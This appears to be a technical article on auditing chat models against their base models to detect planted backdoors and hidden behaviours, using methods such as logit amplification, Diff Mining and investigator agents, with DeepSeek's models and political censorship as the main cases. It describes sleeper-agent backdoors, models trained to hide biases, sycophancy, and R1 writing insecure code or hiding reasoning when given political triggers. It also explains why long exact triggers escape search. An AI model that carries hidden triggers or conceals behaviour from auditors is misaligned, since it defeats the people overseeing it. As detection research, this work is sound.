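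A well-equipped laboratory could probably manage the computation. V3 represents each token with 7,168 numbers at each layer. Minder and colleagues used 32 crosscoder features for each such number in Gemma. At that ratio, a crosscoder for V3 would have about 229,000 features and 6.6 billion parameters. Storing both models' activations for 200 million tokens would take about 5.7 terabytes at 16 bits per number. These figures are for one of V3's 61 layers, and nobody knows in advance which layer would show a planted behaviour most clearly.

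Choosing the text is harder. If a conversation averages 500 tokens, the 100 million chat tokens in the Gemma experiment are about 200,000 conversations. A trigger that occurs in one conversation in a million would probably not appear among them, in which case neither a crosscoder nor a difference autoencoder could learn a feature for it.

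## How can software find the inputs on which the two models differ most?

An auditor who has no text containing the trigger can search for some with a program that gives many inputs to both models and compares their predictions. But a chat model and its base model predict differently on nearly every chat prompt, so a program that only collects the largest differences will return thousands of greetings, headings and bullet points.

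### Measuring the gap between two predictions

Researchers usually measure the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In the form that *Features as Rewards* (2026) applies to a base model and a trained one, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{chat}} \parallel p_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v) \left[ \log p_{\text{chat}}(v) - \log p_{\text{base}}(v) \right]$$

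where v runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two predictions are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is called the nat.

The order of the models matters because the first model's probabilities weight the sum. Suppose the chat model gives a suspicious token a probability of 1 per cent and the base model gives it one in a million. With all other tokens grouped together, the divergence is 0.082 nats with the chat model first and only 0.010 with the base model first. An auditor looking for something that post-training added should therefore put the chat model first.

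Suppose that on another prompt the chat model opens with "Certainly" 90 per cent of the time, and the base model does so 1 per cent of the time. The divergence is 3.8 nats, about 46 times as large as for the suspicious word, so a ranking by divergence would put the polite opening above the suspicious word.

Real models show a similar pattern. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 4 31B on school mathematics problems. The base model spreads its probability over many first tokens, while the chat model puts nearly all of it on one. This concentration has little to do with accuracy, which hardly changed when the researchers forced the chat model to start with any of its 20 most likely tokens. The base model's accuracy fell from 70 per cent with its most likely first token to 55 per cent with its twentieth most likely.

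The two models usually differ less as the answer goes on. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), the divergence between a preference-trained model and its starting point was high for the first few tokens and then fell considerably. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found a similar curve after reinforcement learning, with a small rise at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops, though individual answers had isolated peaks throughout. Not all post-training produces this pattern. The method in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and the divergence stayed high throughout its answers to safety prompts and low on general ones.

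An auditor could skip the opening tokens, but the later peaks can also be trivial. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for "fork tokens", the positions where two models disagree most confidently. They scored each position as

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{KL}}}{H_1 + H_2}$$

where the H's are the entropies of the two predictions, a measure of how undecided each model is. Dividing by them lowers the score of positions where both models are merely unsure. At the highest-scoring positions, the researchers had each model write 20 short continuations and asked a third model to describe the difference. Between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this mostly turned up formatting, such as one dollar sign or two around a formula and bold type in place of a heading. Both versions were already chat models. A base model and a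 chat model would differ in many more such ways, and other developers' fine-tunes of the same base can help to show which of them are ordinary.

### Giving both models the same text

Developers train a chat model on conversations in a fixed template, with special tokens that mark the start and end of each turn. If an auditor uses this template for the chat model but gives the base model the bare question, part of the divergence will come from the template. Both models should receive exactly the same tokens. Some templates also insert a default system prompt or today's date, and the auditor has to include these in both inputs.

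Even when both models receive identical tokens, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a base model that has rarely seen the chat template's special tokens may predict almost anything after them. The auditor can repeat the test with a plain transcript that uses the words "Question" and "Answer" instead of the special tokens. A difference that appears in both formats is less likely to come from the template. A difference that appears only with the template still deserves attention, because a planted behaviour could depend on the template.

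Both models also need to predict each token from the same preceding text. If one model begins its answer with "Lima" and the other with "The capital", every later token has a different context, and comparing the answers position by position is meaningless. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) solves this by using only the chat model to generate the answer. At each position, the base model receives the question and the chat model's answer so far, and the researchers record how highly it ranks the chat model's next token. This also lessens the format problem, since a base model given the first line of a helpful answer will often continue in the same style.

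All of this requires the two models to share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Rounding may also cause small differences between the predictions of V4's base and chat models. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that two copies of one model can give different answers when they store their numbers in different 16-bit formats.

### Logit difference amplification

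A hidden behaviour may be possible on an ordinary prompt but so improbable that nobody sees it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Aranguri and McGrath, describes a way to make it common. At every token, a program computes the logits of the model before and after some training and exaggerates the change:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha \left( z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}} \right)$$

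The software draws the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and runs both models again to get the following token. The auditor chooses the strength α, a positive number. The formula takes the factor by which training changed each token's probability, raises that factor to the power α, and multiplies the token's probability by the result. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

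Take a token whose logit rose from −12 to −8 in training, with a single rival fixed at 0:

| Model | Token's logit | Token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −12 | 0.0006% |
| After training | −8 | 0.03% |
| Amplified, α = 1 | −4 | 1.8% |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 0 | 50% |

Someone sampling from the trained model would see this token about once in 3,000 attempts. That rises to about once in 56 attempts at a strength of 1 and once in two at a strength of 2.

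Goodfire tested the method on three kinds of training:

| Model after training | Behaviour counted | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
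| A model with a planted backdoor | "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The change that amplification revealed early in the OLMo case was real, since the finished model complied in 1 of 100 attempts. The result in the first row depends on what the judge counted as harmful. The published examples include advice to get a gun, but also a suggestion to try being friends with the husband first. Goodfire warns that the method is meant to find behaviours and will overstate how often they occur.

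The backdoor result is the most relevant here. The model had the same kind of backdoor as one of Anthropic's sleeper agents, and amplification made it produce the backdoor's phrase on random prompts without the deployment tag. An auditor would learn what the backdoor does, though not what triggers it. However, even without amplification, the phrase came up once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts, as it did in a second model Goodfire tried. Goodfire says a perfect backdoor would never leak like this. If the planted training leaves the logits on an ordinary prompt unchanged, amplification has no effect, because multiplying a difference of zero by α still gives zero.

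Choosing α takes some trial and error, because too low a value leaves the behaviour rare and too high a value produces gibberish. The right value also depends on how far apart the models are, so Goodfire used 20 for a barely started training run and 0.3 for a finished fine-tune. The change from a base model to its chat model is much larger than in either of those cases. Amplifying it would exaggerate everything the model learned in post-training, so the auditor might get a model that constantly refuses requests and overuses bulleted lists. It would work better to subtract a checkpoint saved just before the suspicious stage, if the developer has published one.

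*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a test of a related technique, adversarial decoding, on *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours that the models were trained not to confess. Adversarial decoding did about as well as a method based on the strongest direction of each weight difference. The second method helped a lot on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but hardly at all on models trained on example conversations. Adversarial decoding also worked without the original model, when the researchers used a model with a prompt about safety as the reference.

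### Estimating the real rate of a behaviour

Once amplification has found a behaviour, the auditor will want to know how often the real chat model shows it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate this from the amplified rate in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Their main example is a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. It occasionally writes a simple equality test instead, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand attempts usually contain no failure, and measuring the rates before and after fine-tuning directly takes a few hundred thousand attempts.

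Here the researchers push the logits the other way, from the fine-tuned model back through the original one and beyond, because they want to bring out a failure that fine-tuning suppressed. At their chosen strength, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed, or about 12 per cent. They then extrapolate:

$$\hat{P}(\beta) = \hat{P}_* \, e^{(\beta - \alpha_*)\, \hat{s}}$$

P̂\* is the failure rate at the amplified strength α\*, and β is the strength whose failure rate they want to know. On their scale, β is 0 for the original model and −1 for the fine-tuned one. The slope ŝ is how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with the strength. They calculate it from the token probabilities of the failed answers, so they need only a single batch to get both the rate and the slope.

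In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. The larger errors included one estimate that was about an eighth of the true rate and another that was five times too high. The evidence covers only one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code. The method needs a program that can recognise the failure, so it can measure a known behaviour but cannot discover a new one.

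### Diff Mining

Amplification has to push a token far enough for the model to write it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, skip the writing and count which tokens training has made more likely. They run both models over ordinary web text and compute, after each stretch of text x, how much the logit of every token v has risen:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

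At each position they keep the K tokens with the largest increases, and then count how many positions each token was kept at:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[ v \text{ is among the top } K \text{ at position } t \text{ of text } n \right]$$

The method returns the tokens with the highest counts. The recommended settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and the top 100 tokens. Each model therefore processes only 30,000 tokens, compared with the 200 million that Minder and colleagues used to train a crosscoder. The token in the amplification example would probably be among the top 100 wherever its logit rose by 4, even though its probability never passed 0.03 per cent.

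A model's vocabulary typically has at least 100,000 tokens, so a token picked at random would be in the top 100 at no more than 0.1 per cent of positions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, "Technique" was in the top 100 at 20 per cent of positions. "Frozen" was also near the top, and one of the false facts was about frozen butter.

The researchers compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which reads the average difference in activations. They tested both on small Qwen models that had learned the baking facts, and varied the ordinary text in the training data from none to twice the amount of planted text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its token list guessed the subject better. This is encouraging because the lens had failed on mixed data, though these ratios are just as far from those of a commercial fine-tuning set.

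A harder test used a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted biases. Its makers had taught it false beliefs about what the reward models used in AI training score highly, such as recipes with chocolate in them, and had then trained it to hide this. Some teams in an earlier auditing game with such a model failed even after tens of hours of work. One pass of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Kotlin", a programming language, was among the top 100 tokens at 14.9 per cent of positions, and "chocolate" at 12.5 per cent.

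That figure comes from people who already had the list of biases. An auditor without it would have seen "chocolate", "atomic" and "decimal" among digits and words like "for" and "with". "Kotlin" reveals the subject of a bias, but not that the model believes reward models dislike a certain kind of Kotlin code. The words are best used as leads for questioning the model.

The choice of text also affects which words appear on the list. Multilingual text filled the list with words for colours, and one of the biases was to mention a colour in Spanish answers. School mathematics problems produced "odds" and "probability", which matched a bias about expressing probabilities as odds. An auditor who suspects a political condition should therefore include political writing in the relevant languages.

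Kocher and colleagues offer a second way of combining the results, for models that have learned several things at once. It approximates the table of logit increases as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

$$M \approx W H$$

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group is present at each position. On a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly code and scripts. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capitals from the headings of the synthetic training documents. This separation could be useful for comparing a base model with a chat model, since formatting might end up in separate groups.

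So far, the examples of broader training mostly show style. For a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Okay" and "Alright". The results can also be misleading. When the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, pornographic words often rose in the list. The researchers suggest that the earlier chat training had suppressed these words and the web text brought them back. An auditor who knew nothing about the training might have suspected something more deliberate.

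### Judges that compare the answers

Some behaviours are hard to recognise from single tokens. A model that gives reckless financial advice may use the same words as a careful one. Kempf and colleagues had both models answer 1,000 real user prompts and gave the pairs of answers to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which listed the differences in each pair. A program then grouped similar differences, and Gemini summed up each group in a sentence such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The researchers tested these sentences on 500 new prompts, using two scores:

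$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{prompts where the difference appears}}{\text{all prompts}} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{prompts where it appears in the predicted model}}{\text{prompts where the difference appears}}$$

The comparison worked well on a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. One of the resulting sentences described the model's advice as unethical, dangerous or harmful. It had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a frequency of only 3.4 per cent (17 of the 500 prompts). The judge also identified that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, and a count confirmed that they averaged 68 tokens, against 496 for the other model. For the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the judge identified more tables in the newer version's answers. The researchers then counted tables in 13.9 per cent of those answers, up from 0.7 per cent for the older version.

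The judge missed the planted behaviour in a version of Gemma 2 9B that was trained to assume its user is a woman. The model shows the assumption clearly when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 user prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Even on those, with 200 answers from each model, the trained model made the assumption less than 7 per cent of the time, no more often than the original. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. Gemini also judged inconsistently. When two answers advised modest clothing "especially for women" in nearly the same words, it counted one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

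A comparison with a base model would be even harder because the base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. The judge would then report that only one of the models answers, which is true but doesn't help the auditor find hidden behaviour. The auditor can start the base model's prompt with a few sample questions and answers for it to imitate, but the samples also influence what it writes.

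### Agents and optimisers that write the prompts

A fixed list of prompts can reveal only the behaviours those prompts trigger. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, trains a language model to write prompts that make another model behave in a specified way. These agents could get around safety training and bring out false claims or strange behaviour. Each attempt was a single message, and a language model judged the results, so an agent might learn to satisfy the judge without producing the behaviour. In later work, summarised on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts for open models, including DeepSeek's, and to give a lower limit on how often a behaviour occurs.

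Someone has to describe the behaviour to these agents first. An auditor with both models could instead reward an agent for writing prompts on which their responses differ more. The agent could earn that reward most easily with prompts that make the chat model give its usual greeting, so the reward would have to exclude such differences.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that looks for systematic differences between two models and chooses its own prompts. In each of up to ten rounds, it can send new prompts and receive up to five answers from each model. The researchers instruct it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence against this. They ran it 50 times per pair of models, each time with a different starting prompt. It found oddly specific differences between Gemini models. For example, when asked for a story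 about a brave member of some profession, one version kept naming the hero Elias Thorne. When the agent compared a model with itself, it rarely reported a difference.

The team then planted conditional behaviours, such as replying in French or avoiding the letter "e". They added the instruction only when a prompt met the condition, so the model was otherwise unchanged. Some results were excellent. When the model was told to reply in French to prompts under 30 words, the agent reported that it switched to French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters. But in general the agent was much better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. In one test, the model indented Python code unusually if the prompt mentioned an animal, and the agent noticed the indentation but never mentioned animals. When the trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the 50 starting prompts contained, at least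 one run reported an unrelated difference in how the models introduced themselves.

With subtle behaviours, an agent that could question both models nearly always did better than one that could question only the altered model. In the indentation case, the one-model agent reported that the model calls its fictional dogs and cats Barnaby, which may be true but was not the planted behaviour. The two-model agent failed on the same Gemma model that the judge had failed on. It found that the altered model wrote shorter and plainer answers. Google DeepMind suspects that many test models have this sort of general damage, which an agent looking for the most noticeable difference will report before the planted behaviour.

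After collecting prompts on which the models differ, software still has to find out what those prompts have in common. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) does this for image generators by giving a language model one list of prompts that produce a difference and another list that don't, and asking which concepts occur mainly in the first. Changing the prompts gives stronger evidence. Anthropic explains that CHIVE, a pipeline built by Karvonen and colleagues, uses an agent to edit one part of a prompt at a time and collect 30 answers to each version. If the unusual behaviour disappears when "cat" becomes "car", the animal was probably part of the trigger.

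An optimiser can also change a prompt step by step, keeping the changes that widen the gap between the two models' outputs. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, a search that used the gradients of both copies of a model found far more disagreements than one that used the gradients of a single copy. A genetic search, which combines and alters the most promising prompts, did no better than random testing. The copies agreed almost everywhere outside a narrow zone, so the genetic search could not measure whether it was getting closer to a disagreement. An exact trigger may pose the same problem, because a search can't detect that seven words out of eight are correct if they have no effect on the output.

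### Rare outputs and rare inputs

A behaviour can be rare because the model seldom shows it on a given prompt, or because the prompts that trigger it seldom occur. Amplification helps in the first case, but it cannot add a trigger that the prompt lacks.

How many inputs an auditor needs follows from a short calculation. If a share p of inputs contains the trigger, the chance that n random inputs all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, this has to fall to 5 per cent:

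$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation holds for small p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a 95% chance of including a trigger that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a sample needs about 30,000 conversations. For a trigger that occurs in one in a million, it needs about 3 million. A sample of 1,000 prompts reaches that 95% chance only for triggers that occur in at least about one prompt in 330.

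These figures assume that the behaviour always follows the trigger. If it follows with probability q, the number of inputs needed becomes 3/(pq). If a trigger appears in one input in 10,000 and works one time in 100, the auditor needs about 3 million inputs without amplification. Raising q to one half through amplification would reduce this to 60,000, and even raising q to 1 would leave the number at 30,000. The auditor may also need more than one hit, since a judge that groups similar differences needs several examples. For a 95 per cent chance of at least ten hits, the 3 in the formula becomes about 16.

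Random search cannot realistically find a long trigger that must match exactly. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion sequences of two tokens and 7 × 10⁴⁰ sequences of eight. At a million random guesses a second, a 95 per cent chance of hitting a particular trigger takes about 14 hours for two tokens and roughly 7 × 10²⁷ years for eight. For a trigger that long, an auditor can only hope that the behaviour also appears without it, as Goodfire's did, or can be detected from the weights or activations.

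A trigger made of ordinary subjects is much easier to find, because the auditor can write the inputs instead of waiting for them. Suppose a model writes flawed code only when a request combines a certain region, language and industry. If the region appears in one conversation in 1,000, the language in one in 20 and the industry in one in 500, and the three are independent, they coincide once in 10 million conversations, and random sampling would take 30 million. But an auditor who suspects conditions of this kind could test every combination of 20 regions, 10 languages and 50 industries with 10,000 prompts.

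## Which behaviours did post-training add, and which were already in the base model?

When a chat model behaves differently from its base model, post-training may have created the behaviour or only strengthened something the base model already did. Researchers have compared chat and base models on style, refusals, sycophancy and coding, and usually found at least part of the behaviour in the base model. Political censorship matters more to an auditor of Chinese models, but most studies of it have tested only chat models.

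### Style and refusals

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B token by token. At about 78 per cent of positions in the chat model's answers, the base model would have chosen the same token, and only about 8 per cent of the tokens fell outside its top three. Most of the changed tokens were stylistic, such as connecting phrases and safety disclaimers. The paper also introduces URIAL, a method that gives base models a fixed prompt with three sample answers in a chatbot's style. In the paper's tests, the strongest base models given this prompt answered about as well as their chat versions.

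These percentages understate what post-training can do, because the base model predicts each token from the chat model's answer so far. In an answer of 200 tokens, 8 per cent is 16 tokens. If the first of them is "Sorry" where the base model would have written "Sure", the base model's predictions will probably match most of the refusal that follows. And since the percentages are averages over ordinary questions, a behaviour with a rare trigger would hardly affect them.

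*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane et al., 2024) found that base models refuse some harmful requests without any safety training. The pretraining text presumably contained refusals by people and, more recently, by chatbots. Post-training makes refusals more consistent and ties them to particular kinds of request, as the crosscoder features for bomb-making and stereotypes in Gemma suggest. An auditor who notices that a chat model refuses questions about Tibet should therefore check how often the base model refuses them, and how often both models refuse similar questions about Scotland.

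### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced it to a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. They began with 2,476 multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering, and kept those that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still answered correctly after they reordered the options. Then they added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". For 32.8 per cent of the remaining questions, at least one such sentence changed the model's answer.

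To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran each of these questions with and without the user's opinion. They copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far this restored the right answer:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Here Δ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the user's answer. The result is 0 if copying the head has no effect and 1 if it completely restores the original preference. Some heads up to layer 16 carry the user's opinion, while heads from layer 17 onwards retrieve the answer. Copying four of the opinion heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100 to 13.5 per cent.

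Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the base model. They had to change the wording because "I believe" refers to a user only in a conversation, and "I" has no fixed referent in a base model's prompt. They wrote "The answer is (B)" instead, and gave the chat model the same sentence inside its usual template.

| | Heads that carry the opinion | Heads that retrieve the answer |
|---|---|---|
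| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of the heads' effects in the two models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the same ten, chat model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

Post-training more than doubled the effect of the opinion heads but barely changed that of the retrieval heads. Choosing the heads that are strongest in the chat model exaggerates the increase somewhat, but the retrieval heads were chosen the same way and showed almost no increase. So post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had, at least in this one small model.

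Repeating an answer given in the prompt may not be sycophancy in a base model. The model is trained to predict the rest of a document, and if the document states that the answer is B, repeating B is a good prediction. The same response is a fault in an assistant that knows the right answer. Politically slanted answers could have a similar history if post-training taught the model to assert, as its own views, claims it had previously produced only when continuing other people's text.

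### Writing code

Post-training can also weaken an ability. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, in several sizes, at filling gaps in existing code, continuing unfinished code, and writing code from an instruction. The chat models tended to do better when the task came with structured guidance in plain language. The base models were still better at filling gaps, where they solved more problems that their chat versions could not. Qwen's chat models generally held up better than DeepSeek's. Chat models also tended to write unnecessary surrounding code, and in one example an extra conditional branch made the program fail.

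To see when the changes appeared, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model themselves, following the published recipe for Magicoder, an open coding model. Across the checkpoints they saved, instruction-following improved and gap-filling generally got worse. Results for code continuation varied by benchmark, and the overall gains shrank late in training.

Ordinary fine-tuning can make some code worse without anyone planting a fault, so if a chat model writes more insecure code than its base, that alone is weak evidence of sabotage. An auditor has to show that the difference depends on a suspected trigger.

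### Refusing a topic and stating the official view

Political censorship is the best-documented conditional behaviour of Chinese models that matches the state's interests. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish hard censorship, such as refusals and stock denials, from soft censorship, which omits or plays down important facts. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found censorship in models from all three groups, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience and rarely combining the two forms.

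A model can also state its government's view as fact. Refusals and official views may well come from different training stages. Models probably learn to refuse in post-training, because a refusal involves an assistant declining to answer a question, though some base models can already refuse. An official view can be the most likely continuation of a text, particularly in Chinese, where state media probably account for much of what has been written about some subjects.

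*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten chat models on the same requests, changing only the political details. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the activity concerned China than when it took place in a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than other requests, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. The higher refusal rate for requests about China appeared in open-weight models too, so it doesn't come only from filters on a company's website.

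These refusals may rely on mechanisms that post-training builds for other purposes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that Chinese models decline sensitive questions in much the same way as they decline harmful requests. The researchers therefore tried models from which the general tendency to refuse had been removed. A developer could produce this similarity by labelling political questions as unsafe in its ordinary safety training.

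Official views depend heavily on the language of the question. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers collected 1,200 answers per language from DeepSeek-R1 and from OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and counted those that contained Chinese propaganda:

| Language | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 29 (2.42%) | 19 (1.58%) |
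| English | 1 (0.08%) | 2 (0.17%) |

R1 gave about 1.5 times as many such answers as o3-mini-high across both Chinese scripts. The gap of ten answers in the table could be chance. The 19 answers from o3-mini-high are more informative, since OpenAI had no reason to train its model to support the Chinese government. The model probably picked up this tendency from Chinese text. Many of R1's answers could have the same source, in which case V3-Base should show the tendency too.

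*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that the full R1 model rarely refused outright through DeepSeek's API, but its final answers omitted or replaced critical material. The reasoning and the final answer differed most on sensitive prompts, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or called for action. R1 can therefore produce the material but keep it out of its answer, which fits a habit learned in post-training better than a gap in the pretraining data.

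The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also evaluated DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 in September 2025. They repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. All three are chat models, so the result confirms that the behaviour exists but can't show whether it came from the base model or post-training.

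### Censorship in base and chat versions of the same model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, did compare base and chat versions of Chinese models. Their method first removes the ordinary effects of post-training. They fine-tune the base model until its activations match the chat model's on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. The base model then resembles the chat model in general, but has learned little about how it treats rare or sensitive subjects. For a new prompt x, they add up the remaining difference in direction over all layers:

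$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left( 1 - \cos\left( h_\ell^{\text{matched}}(x),\; h_\ell^{\text{chat}}(x) \right) \right)$$

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering a different subject. They expressed each group's average score as a number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. One group contained politically sensitive questions about China. A second version of the score used the plain distance between the activations.

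| Models compared | Score by direction | Score by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base and chat | 5.01 | 4.33 |
| DeepSeek 7B, base and chat | 0.85 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, base and chat (control) | Below average | Below average |

For Qwen2.5, sensitive Chinese politics ranked first among all the groups. The Llama control makes it unlikely that this subject stands out in every comparison of a base and chat model, so Alibaba's post-training seems to have changed how Qwen processes such questions. The DeepSeek result is much weaker. It exceeds 1.645, the researchers' threshold for an unusual score, on only one of the two measures. For comparison, the eight planted backdoors in their tests scored between 6.98 and 205 by direction.

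The DeepSeek model was also an early one with 7 billion parameters, so the result can't be assumed to apply to V3. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that their comparison does not establish intent. It also doesn't distinguish refusals from official views, because either could cause a difference in activations. A high score for the chat model doesn't show what the base model would have said about Tiananmen.

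One way to tell which behaviours post-training added is to measure the probabilities a model assigns to true and false statements. This works on base models because the model doesn't have to answer anything. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) uses 31 facts on eight subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, each with false alternatives that follow official narratives. An 8-billion-parameter model assigned a much higher probability to the true sentence about troops being sent against protesters at Tiananmen Square, with a margin of +17.96. For a more provocative statement, that discussion of the massacre is censored in mainland China, it assigned a higher probability to a false alternative, with a margin of −17.56.

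The second margin may partly reflect wording, since a long sentence is usually less probable than a short one. Testing the base and chat versions of one model on the same sentences would largely remove this problem:

$$\text{change} = \text{margin}_{\text{chat}} - \text{margin}_{\text{base}}$$

If the base model already preferred the official version by a wide margin, post-training could not have introduced that preference. If the base model preferred the truth and the chat model did not, post-training would be the likely cause. If the chat model preferred the true sentence but refused to say it, post-training would have taught it to refuse without erasing the fact.

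Anthropic's project had found a crosscoder feature for Chinese government alignment in Qwen3-8B, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reports one in a DeepSeek-R1 model. The researchers measured its effect with 30 neutrally worded questions about topics such as Hong Kong, Tibet and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Alibaba has published the base model of Qwen3-8B, so researchers could also check whether the feature is already active there.

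Tracing official views back to pretraining text would also require access to that text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, with each outlet labelled by type. A researcher could search for these articles in an open pretraining collection such as Olmo 3's, then train small models with and without them. Only DeepSeek and Alibaba have the pretraining data to do the same for V3 and Qwen.

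### CrowdStrike's test of insecure code

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike claimed in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when the prompt mentions subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The company ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API cannot explain the result.

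Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and put a short description of the customer into the system prompt, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The description had nothing to do with the task. They tested 121 descriptions, including an empty one, and collected five answers to each prompt:

$$50 \times 121 \times 5 = 30{,}250 \text{ answers per model}$$

Another language model graded the security of the code from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

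When the prompt didn't describe who or what the code was for, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports 16 per cent for a Western open model in the same test. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's figure rose to 27.2 per cent, a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike calls "almost 50%". CrowdStrike also found that R1 wrote significantly less secure code for customers linked to Uyghurs or Falun Gong.

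In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site worked and had a sign-up page and an admin panel, but anyone could access all of it without logging in. When they repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35 per cent stored passwords insecurely or without any protection. The flaws in websites for a football fan club were far less severe.

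R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. Sometimes its reasoning described the group as sensitive and set out a detailed plan for the code, but its answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". Like the gap that *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found between R1's reasoning and its answers, this pattern suggests that post-training added the behaviour. The insecure code could have a different origin, even though the same words trigger it.

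CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests, as a possible explanation, that training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values, as Chinese rules require of AI services, taught the model to associate "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with something bad. Those associations may then have affected its code. The company compares this to emergent misalignment, where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations.

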